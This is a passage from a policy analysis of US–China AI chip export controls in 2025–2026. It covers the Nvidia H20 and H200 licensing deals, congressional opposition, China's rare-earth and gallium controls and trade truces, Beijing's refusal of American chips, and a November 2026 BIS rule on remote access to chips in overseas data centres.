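Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) called the logic of the deal highly questionable, because successive administrations had justified the controls on grounds of security rather than revenue. If the H20 would help China's armed forces, a payment to the Treasury does nothing to reduce the danger. Bessent answered that the H20 raised no national security issue (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This defended the payment but abandoned the reason officials had given four months earlier for restricting the chip. The payment was also legally doubtful,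 because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The arrangement restored access to the H20 on paper, but Chinese developers got hardly any of the chips. In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had still not published a regulation to put the 15 per cent payment into effect (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but left those sales out of its forecast. Beijing was meanwhile discouraging purchases. In November Nvidia reported essentially no data-centre chip sales to China for the quarter (Fortune, 2025).

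### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced a revenue share for the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the government would take 25 per cent, a higher rate than for the H20. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) that August had thought the H20 arrangement was a one-off that came out of the trade talks.

The BIS rule of 15 January 2026 allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gave as an example, only just qualifies. AMD advertises memory bandwidth of 6,000 and 1,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has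 a TPP of about 36,000 and exceeds both limits. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit one existing product from each company.

Two law firms, in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) and a client note from Baker McKenzie, set out what an exporter must show to get that review:

- **Supply:** the chip is already on sale in the United States, and the exports will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need.
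- **Volume:** shipments to China and Macau total no more than half of what American customers have received of the same product, measured by computing power. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send China up to 500,000.
- **Testing:** an independent American laboratory has confirmed the specifications of each shipment, on American soil.
- **Customers:** the buyer will screen its own users and keep out military and blacklisted ones, including those who would use the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users from China and seven other countries.

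The policy covers only chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. On 14 January Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips, but exempted those meant for use by American data centres, researchers and start-ups. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips passing through on their way abroad. Baker McKenzie concludes that the rule and the tariff together carry out Trump's announcement. Washington probably also chose this route because the Constitution bars taxes on exports, which was the problem with the 15 per cent arrangement, but allows taxes on imports.

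This did loosen the legal controls, but only narrowly, because BIS kept its presumption of denial for H200s shipped to China from third countries and for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

### Opposition in Congress

Members of both parties objected to the H20 reversal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, had supported the April restriction and demanded an explanation from Commerce. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that American start-ups and universities were waiting months or years for chips while Nvidia prepared to supply China. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote that they no longer trusted that the administration was following the process Congress set in 2018, in which several departments weigh the evidence.

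Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said China had spent more than 40 years trying to make security controls a negotiable part of trade. "They have finally succeeded," he said. He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking tools if Washington was willing to trade its restrictions away.

The GAIN AI Act came closer than any other chip export bill to becoming law in 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December. Days before Trump announced the H200 decision, senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have stopped BIS from loosening the limits on China for 30 months. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee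 approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by a large majority. It would let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can block arms sales. Morgan Lewis advised exporters to watch H.R. 6996, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, which it thought could ease or tighten the controls.

None of these bills kept the H200 out of China, since Nvidia was still shipping it there under licence in the autumn of 2026. But Congress may have influenced the terms. The January rule's supply conditions closely resemble the central idea of the GAIN AI Act and address Warren's complaint, and neither Nvidia nor Beijing had a reason to want these conditions.

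### What Nvidia shipped, and the halt of November 2026

By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing then limited their imports. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

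Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported for the quarter. These sales cannot account for most of the Hong Kong stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips comes to $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Stockpile counts and quarterly revenue are therefore separate measures of Chinese access, and neither shows how many chips Chinese developers are running.

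On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping" these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She also said that Nvidia's forecast included no such sales. The forecast alone would have been weak evidence of a halt, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China and then sold $2.4 billion of them there.

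Nvidia may have halted the sales because of political pressure or for the commercial reason that so many chips were already stuck in Hong Kong. Huang had resigned the week before amid a scandal, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) connected the halt with heightened scrutiny of the company's China business. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls, to which its trade compliance staff would report directly (Tao and Chi, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, 2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The timing weakly favours political pressure.

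The halt should not be counted as a change in export controls, because Nvidia, not BIS, stopped the shipments, even though the company had American approval. An observer who tracked only sales would have thought controls had tightened, although no government had issued an order.

### Testing the explanations

Each of the four main explanations for the loosenings leads us to expect something different:

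| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected terms | Expected link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade for rare earths | Soon after a Chinese concession | A matching promise from Beijing | Possible, if AI was part of the talks |
| Keeping China dependent on American chips | When Chinese chips become a serious alternative | Chips better than China's, in large numbers | None |
| Revenue | Payment agreed before or with the decision | An enforceable charge and few limits on volume | None |
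| Company lobbying | Soon after the company's meetings with officials | Close to what the company asked for | None |

The trade explanation has good support for the H20, since Bessent, Lutnick and Sacks all endorsed it publicly, but the dates fit it less well. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* reports that Commerce had lifted its curbs on chip-design software by 3 July, apparently under the framework from Geneva and London. If the H20 was part of the same bargain, it is odd that its release had to wait until after Huang's visit, though the two governments may have carried out the bargain in stages. In TechCentral's *Trump U-turn on Nvidia spurs talk of grand bargain with China* (2025), Bloomberg saw the reversal as a step towards a series of wider agreements. Any such progress proved fragile when China announced much broader rare-earth controls that October.

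The trade explanation is weaker for the H200. Reuters describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated between Washington and Beijing, and Trump announced it weeks after a summit with Xi. But Trump wrote in the announcement that he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively, and he named no Chinese concession. In May 2026, as news emerged that Washington had cleared H200 sales to several Chinese firms after a summit in Beijing, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Bessent's record in June 2025 is a reason to be wary of such denials, but nobody in the administration followed Greer's denial with a claim like Lutnick's about the magnets.

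Officials described the dependence strategy in two conflicting ways. Bessent's test was whether China already had an equivalent chip, so that selling the American one would give nothing away. Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead" by selling chips better than China could make. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) treated Lutnick's version as the administration's explanation for the H20. Pan (2025) reported in *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism* that Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett defended the sales as a way to avoid speeding up China's own chip development. The H200 passes Lutnick's test but fails Bessent's, because Chinese chips still did not match it in November 2026.

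The terms of the January rule were poorly suited to making Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. That strategy would have meant selling them as many chips as possible at low prices. Washington instead limited the number of chips, added a 25 per cent tariff and required buyers to disclose their customers to the US government, all of which made Huawei's chips more attractive. Officials may well have believed in the strategy, but it did not determine the rule.

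Revenue cannot explain the original H20 decision, because Trump announced the 15 per cent payment four weeks after Nvidia had received its assurance. At most, it explains why Washington did not issue the licences until August. With the H200, payment was part of the decision from the start, but the sums are small. Twenty-five per cent of $2.4 billion is $600 million, or about 0.03 per cent of what the federal government spends in three months. Trump's account of his talk with Huang suggests that he wanted payment in return for doing a company a favour, rather than because he needed the money.

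Lobbying is the explanation that best fits the timing. Nvidia received its H20 assurance within four days of Huang's meeting with Trump, and the H200 decision followed months of his lobbying. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the H200 arrangement as brokered by Huang and Trump without Beijing's involvement. Huang argued in public that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". But he did not get everything he wanted. The government imposed the H20 restriction in the same month that he attended an expensive dinner at Trump's Florida club, and in August 2025 Nvidia asked to sell a modified Blackwell chip, which the January rule does not allow.

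The best explanation for the H20 decision is that Huang's lobbying persuaded Trump at a time when loosening the controls could also serve as a concession to China in the trade talks. The H200 decision looks more like an understanding between Trump and Nvidia, in which the company would pay for looser controls, and the trade truce made the decision easier. Both explanations deserve only moderate confidence, because the main evidence for Trump's motives is what he and his officials chose to say. The H20 decision is some evidence that Washington will bargain with Beijing over chips. The H200 decision is weaker evidence of that, but it also shows how far policy towards China could depend on one executive's access to the president.

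### Whether either decision was linked to AI risk

Trump, Bessent, Lutnick, Sacks and Hassett explained these decisions in terms of magnets, tariffs, Huawei, American jobs and money. None of them presented loosening the controls as a reward for Chinese cooperation on AI risk, or as a way to start talks about that risk.

The January rule is better evidence than their remarks, because BIS attached a long list of conditions and could have added one about AI safety. BIS did not ask Beijing for any commitment on AI or require Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The rule's laboratory tests check the chip's performance. The condition that comes closest to covering AI models bars buyers that rent out computing power from passing the weights of models trained on the chips to customers not named in the licence. That condition keeps models away from users Washington distrusts,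 which Washington would want even if it had no interest in an agreement on AI.

Neither the terms nor the public explanations support the idea that Washington loosened the H200 controls in exchange for the incident channel of September 2026, which came eight months later. The two governments could have linked the two in private, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

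## How to read China's rare-earth controls and its refusal of American chips

China has answered American controls mainly by restricting exports of minerals that foreign factories cannot easily replace. The broadest of these restrictions, in October 2025, led to a truce within three weeks, so a new restriction does not necessarily mean that relations are getting worse. Beijing has also held back purchases of the H20 and H200 chips after Washington loosened its controls on both, and worsening relations cannot explain why a government would turn down a concession.

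### Why rare earths give Beijing leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts and often cannot do without. China accounts for most of the world's mining and more than 90 per cent of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Refining matters more than mining because ore from California or Australia is of little use until someone separates the metals in it. They are difficult to separate because they are chemically very similar, and few plants outside China can separate the heavier ones.

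Chipmaking machines use rare earths in magnets that help position silicon wafers and in coatings that protect etching chambers. Dysprosium and terbium keep magnets working at high temperatures, so they are important for electric cars and missiles. An F-35 fighter contains more than 400 kilograms of rare earths, according to the Pentagon. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, whereas Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in one quarter when Washington restricted the H20 chip. Beijing therefore loses little revenue by stopping exports, but its customers may have to halt production.

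Replacing Chinese supply takes years. SMM's *China's Rare Earth Export Controls Temporarily Suspended for One Year*, an analysis by a metals-data company, reports that a heavy rare-earth project in Texas is due to start in 2028, even after its developer brought the date forward. It also describes a magnet plant in Sumter, South Carolina, that planned to reach 2,000 tonnes a year by early 2026. By comparison, American buyers imported more than 7,000 tonnes of magnets from China in 2024. Beijing's leverage will shrink as such plants open, and each new restriction gives investors a reason to build more. American chip controls have the same weakness, because they give Chinese buyers a reason to support Huawei.

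### Each restriction and the American move before it

The table pairs the main Chinese restrictions with the American moves that came just before them. "Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses.

| Chinese move | American move before it | Gap | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024: near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 2 December 2024: controls on memory and chipmaking tools | 1 day | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
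| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 April 2025: tariffs on most countries | 2 days | In force |
| 9 October 2025: five more rare earths, and foreign-made goods | 29 September 2025: affiliates rule | 10 days | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| 22 June 2026: ban on dual-use exports to ten American firms | 8 June 2026: Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies" | 14 days | Outside the truce |

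The December 2024 restriction is the clearest reply to a chip control, because it came a day after the American rules and applied only to the United States. The ministry's notice, which the Guangxi news site 广西新闻网 reprinted in *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. It also refuses licences "in principle" for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightens checks on graphite. The three metals are not rare earths, but China dominates their production too, and they are used in radar, night-vision optics and ammunition. The notice also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes the Chinese goods on to American buyers. Washington had long applied its own controls to resales abroad.

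In April 2025 Beijing responded to tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals to any country: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Washington restricted the H20 chip five days later, so that restriction cannot have prompted the licensing rule. Chinese rare-earth exports plunged in April and May and recovered from June, after agreements with the United States and Europe, according to SunSirs (2026), a commodity-data company that cites customs figures. Exports for the whole of 2025 reached 62,585 tonnes, the most since 2014. That total is a poor guide to how tight the controls were, because the seven restricted metals make up a small part of the tonnage and a factory that lacks dysprosium cannot use lanthanum instead.

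Chip controls entered the dispute a month later, when BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips on 13 May, the day after the two governments agreed a tariff truce in Geneva. China's commerce ministry later cited the warning as one of the ways Washington had undermined the truce. American officials complained that Beijing was issuing rare-earth licences too slowly, and they restricted chip-design software until after the London talks. A licensing system suits this kind of pressure because officials can slow approvals without announcing anything.

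### The affiliates rule and the October 2025 expansion

The affiliates rule closed a gap in the Entity List. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary could usually buy American goods freely unless BIS had listed it too. Under the new rule, any firm at least half owned by listed companies would face the same restrictions as those companies. BIS would add their stakes together, so the rule would cover a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. Sellers would need to check thousands of Chinese firms that BIS had never named.

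The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives two publication dates for the affiliates rule, 30 September 2025 and 20 September 2025. The second is a mistake, because 20 September was a Saturday and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, does not publish at weekends. The bureau put the rule into effect on 29 September, the day before publication. Using the wrong date would double the apparent time Beijing took to respond.

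On 9 October, China's commerce ministry and customs agency issued six announcements, which the newsletter Sinocism collected in *October 9 2025 Ministry of Commerce Export Control actions* (2025). Together they covered five more rare earths, equipment and technology for processing them, superhard materials, and some battery and graphite products. Under the most ambitious one, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products made outside China if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. For a $200,000 machine, the threshold would be $200 worth. Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) described the controls as covering products with "even traces" of certain rare earths.

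Two details suggest that the drafters were copying American methods. The controls on foreign-made goods resemble the foreign direct product rule, which Washington uses to restrict chips made in Taiwan. The ministry also said it would generally refuse licences to companies on its own control lists and to subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by them, the same threshold as in the affiliates rule. It said it would review applications case by case for rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which include all leading AI processors, or to develop AI with potential military uses. Beijing was claiming some control over the supply of advanced chips to everyone, including American AI companies.

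The ministry complained on 12 October that Washington had imposed a series of new restrictions since trade talks in Madrid the month before, and it cited the affiliates rule. But officials are unlikely to have drafted six technical announcements in ten days, so they had probably prepared most of the package earlier. If so, the affiliates rule explains the package's timing and its 50 per cent clause better than it explains why China drew up the package at all. Matching moves by date is also weak evidence in general, because Washington acts against Chinese companies so often that almost any Chinese measure will follow some American one.

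### What the two sides suspended, and until when

Trump answered the October controls by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff and new controls on software. He then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and they agreed a one-year truce. The United States cut tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule and its port fees on Chinese ships. China agreed to buy American soybeans and suspended its new mineral controls.

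The official texts implemented this almost step by step. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), or Announcement 70, suspended all six October announcements until 10 November 2026. Two days later, the ministry's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended the clause on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. In a related shipping dispute, the ministry's *Decision on Suspending the Implementation of Countermeasures Against Five U.S.-Related Subsidiaries* (2025), which covers subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, begins by citing the United States' one-year suspension of its own shipping measures, then suspends China's countermeasures for the same period.

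Both governments extended the truce before it ran out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September 2026 after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The formal steps came in November:

- BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027.
- China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to the same date, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).
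- China also suspended its export controls on 16 American entities for two more months, citing the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).
- The suspension of the clause on gallium, germanium and antimony now runs to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

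If the two governments do nothing to extend the truce, the affiliates rule and the October controls will return after 10 January, but American buyers will still be able to get licences for gallium for another 17 days. A mid-January headline about "China's mineral ban" could therefore describe only some of the controls.

Other restrictions stayed in force. After Busan, the White House described China's promise of general licences for American customers as the de facto removal of the April 2025 controls. But China published no repeal, and Global Rift noted in December 2026 that exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven metals. The state-run Global Times reported in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the ban on dual-use exports to American military users also remained. The law firm Pillsbury said China had paused enforcement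 of the October controls but kept the legal framework, and advised clients to prepare for the controls to return.

### Retaliation or mutual leverage

If China's mineral controls signal a breakdown, we would expect talks to stop after each new control and restrictions to accumulate. If Beijing imposes the controls to gain leverage, we would expect a bargain to follow in which each side lifts restrictions like those it had just imposed.

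October 2025 fits the leverage reading well. The leaders met 21 days after the announcements, and each government suspended its newest measures for the same length of time. April 2025 fits fairly well, since the Geneva truce came 38 days after Beijing imposed the rare-earth licences, although Beijing kept the licences and so kept its leverage. The December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony does not fit. Beijing took about eleven months to suspend it, and did so only as part of a settlement of much larger disputes. The Biden administration had seven weeks left in office when the ban began and little reason to bargain. The ban also hurt fewer companies than the rare-earth controls, which threatened car production in several countries within weeks.

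A Chinese control can look like a sign of breakdown in the short run. For about two weeks in October 2025, tariff threats were growing and Trump was questioning whether to meet Xi. But the two met before the month ended, so lowering the odds of a summit would have been a mistake. Three episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a Chinese control is most likely to bring a truce when it quickly hurts many foreign manufacturers and the American president wants a deal.

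The truce also left room for smaller acts of retaliation. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. Two weeks later, Beijing barred dual-use exports to ten American firms, including drone makers and rare-earth companies, and excluded the products of 46 firms from government purchases, according to *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026) by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC. Between those two moves, Washington held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to a June bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). The centre's August bulletin reported that China tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States on 5 August. Neither government abandoned the Busan suspensions in response, so Chinese retaliation against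 a few named companies is weak evidence that the larger bargain is failing.

The latest extension, for two months rather than a year, is harder to interpret. The shorter term could mean that the governments trust each other less. Bessent gave a different reason, saying that the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". A short deadline keeps pressure on both sides during such talks but leaves little time before the controls return. The outcome around 10 January will be better evidence of the state of relations than the length of the extension.

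### Why Beijing held back chips that Washington allowed

On 31 July 2025, seventeen days after Nvidia announced that Washington would license the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned the company. It asked Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, meaning hidden ways to track it or shut it down remotely. The agency cited American legislators' calls for chips that can report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

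In August Chinese officials advised companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had offended senior Chinese officials and hardened their position. In September the paper reported that regulators had told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

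Beijing rationed the more powerful H200, whereas it had come close to shutting out the H20. In January 2026, according to Reuters, customs authorities told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month Beijing approved a first batch for a few large internet companies, but after that it let in only a fraction of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

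China's pursuit of self-sufficiency best explains this difference. Huawei could offer something comparable to the H20, so Chinese developers lost relatively little by giving it up, and their orders could go to Chinese chipmakers instead. No Chinese chip matched the H200, so refusing it completely would have set back the country's leading AI companies. Beijing also applied its strictest rule to state-funded data centres, where it could most easily create demand for Chinese chips. The policy left Chinese AI companies short of good chips. They wanted more Nvidia chips than officials would let them import, and Huawei could not make enough to replace them, partly because of American controls on memory and chipmaking tools.

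Security was probably a real concern as well, though the charge against the H20 is weak. The Cyberspace Administration published no evidence of a backdoor, and private companies kept running the Nvidia chips they already had. But Chinese officials had reason to be wary of depending on American chips. Washington had already cut off the H20 once, and its conditions for the H200 included tests in American laboratories and disclosure of remote users. Fear of surveillance or another cut-off would also be a reason to seek self-sufficiency, so the security motive is hard to separate from the self-sufficiency one.

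The evidence that China was bargaining is mostly timing. On 15 September 2025, while negotiators were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. After Busan, the White House said that Beijing would end its investigations of American chip companies. By declining the H20, Beijing could also deny that Washington had given it anything valuable and press for things it wanted more, such as high-bandwidth memory. But the restrictions on purchases continued after Busan, when a bargaining tactic should have ended, so bargaining explains the competition case better than it explains the long refusal of chips.

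The evidence suggests that Beijing refused American chips mainly to become self-sufficient. Confidence in this is only moderate, because Beijing published few of its instructions and outsiders know most of them only from press reports. Beijing turned down chips during both the trade war and the truce, so an observer should not count the refusals as signs of poor relations.

### The draft controls on Chinese AI technologies

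On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. Exporting other technologies on the list, including methods of designing AI chips with stacked or closely joined parts, would require a licence.

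The draft would not restrict most of the Chinese AI industry's foreign business. It applies when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when people access them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that developers have already made public, so anyone could still download open models that Chinese companies have released. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day Beijing published the draft, and the public could comment until 15 November.

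No single American move stands out as the trigger. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no country. The inclusion of solar and medical technologies supports the view that Beijing mainly wants to protect industries where China is strong. The ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse of AI, including systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure. AsiaOne links that worry to the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed Beijing but also prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

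### What these moves imply about limits on AI

China's mineral controls provide almost no evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on AI. Beijing used them against tariffs, company blacklists and chip rules, and it asked for no commitment on AI in return for suspending them. The September 2026 summit produced both the truce extension and plans for AI communication, as The Straits Times reported in *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). But Bessent handled AI separately, and Beijing cited only the trade talks when it carried out the extension. A new rare-earth restriction could still delay an AI meeting by putting a summit at risk.

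The truces are slightly more encouraging, because they show that both governments can suspend restrictions of similar weight and keep them suspended for a year. China kept its promises to buy American goods less reliably. Bessent said in September 2026 that Beijing was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on a separate pledge for other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The suspensions were unusually easy to check, because each side could read the other's official notices and count the shipments that arrived. It would be harder to detect whether a country was secretly training a model larger than an agreed limit. Suspended mineral controls are also easy to restore, while a country that paused AI development might not be able to recover the lost time.

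By refusing American chips, Beijing accepted less computing power in the short run so that Washington would have less control over Chinese AI later. This suggests that Beijing wants to keep developing AI without American permission, not that it is showing restraint. The refusal also weakens any plan to offer chips in return for limits on AI, because Beijing is unlikely to concede much for H200s that it will not let its own companies import freely. It might value memory or chipmaking tools more highly.

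Only the draft controls deal with dangers from AI itself, and they are at most a small sign of willingness to limit it. Chinese officials have publicly named a risk that also worries US officials. To apply the controls, they would have to decide which models and agents are too sensitive to export, and a verified limit would require similar judgements. But Beijing drafted the controls alone, and a Chinese company could still develop and use any of the listed systems at home.

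## The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit of November 2026

In the same week of November 2026, the United States tightened its chip controls and talked to China about limits on AI. On 16 November BIS released a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. On a simple reading, the rule should have made such an agreement less likely. Both may have happened because the two governments keep chips and AI safety apart, or because the United States wanted something to bargain with, or the rule's timing may have been due to a scandal at home.

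### What the rule changed

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without reversing it, because it controls the chips rather than the rental service. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this a logical extension of the existing licence requirement for selling chips to those companies.

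The requirement also applies after the chips arrive. An operator that bought them for European customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster adds that suppliers cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content.

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips added together. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit works out as follows:

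12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre could therefore rent up to 758 H200s (about 95 servers of eight chips each) to a Chinese company without a licence. The limit is about 2,400 chips for the older A100 and about 330 for the newer B200.

A developer within the limit could still do serious work. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. A developer with 758 H200s could do the same calculations in roughly 2.7 times as long. Training much larger models on that many chips would take too long. Even at their theoretical peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H200s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation at which the AI diffusion rule would have started to control a model's weights.

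BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, an operator could stay under the threshold by splitting one large cluster between several buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. These would be of little use for training one large model but could work well for answering users' questions, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model. It is less clear how an operator should count many small customers. BIS's summary refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". The firm suggests that businesses comment on both the threshold and the counting method.

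BIS will review these licence applications case by case. On paper, this is less strict than its presumption of denial for sales to China of chips better than the H200. The rule's practical effect will depend on how many applications BIS approves.

Under the rule's second main part, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS also warned that it might punish governments that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

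There are two main exemptions:

- Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licence for the five countries, provided that someone reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.
- The data-centre requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next. BIS says these do not pose the same security threat.

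The second exemption could matter a lot to Chinese internet companies, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems. It will also be hard to police, because chips used to rank videos can also train language models.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, counting from 19 November. A Chinese company that was renting 5,000 H200s in Malaysia before the rule could probably still use them in early December. Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so operators cannot assume that BIS regards their past business as lawful.

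BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to do so.

Finally, the rule formally rescinded most of the AI diffusion rule. BIS had never enforced it, so the repeal hardly affected Chinese companies. Overall, the package tightens controls. It is probably the most important tightening for Chinese AI developers since October 2023, because renting chips abroad had become their main way of using those they could not buy. Confidence is high on the legal direction, but only medium on the practical effect until BIS has ruled on some licence applications.

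### Why the rule came out when it did

BIS justified the rule on security grounds, arguing that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. That explains why the United States might want such a rule, but not why it issued one three days before a summit, since the same argument applied a year earlier.

The rule's authorship is better evidence. BIS's press release attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is very unusual. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, told Stan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads Washington's dealings with Beijing on both trade and AI, so the department that negotiates with China helped write the new restriction. Bessent either expected the talks to continue despite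 the rule or thought it would help him negotiate.

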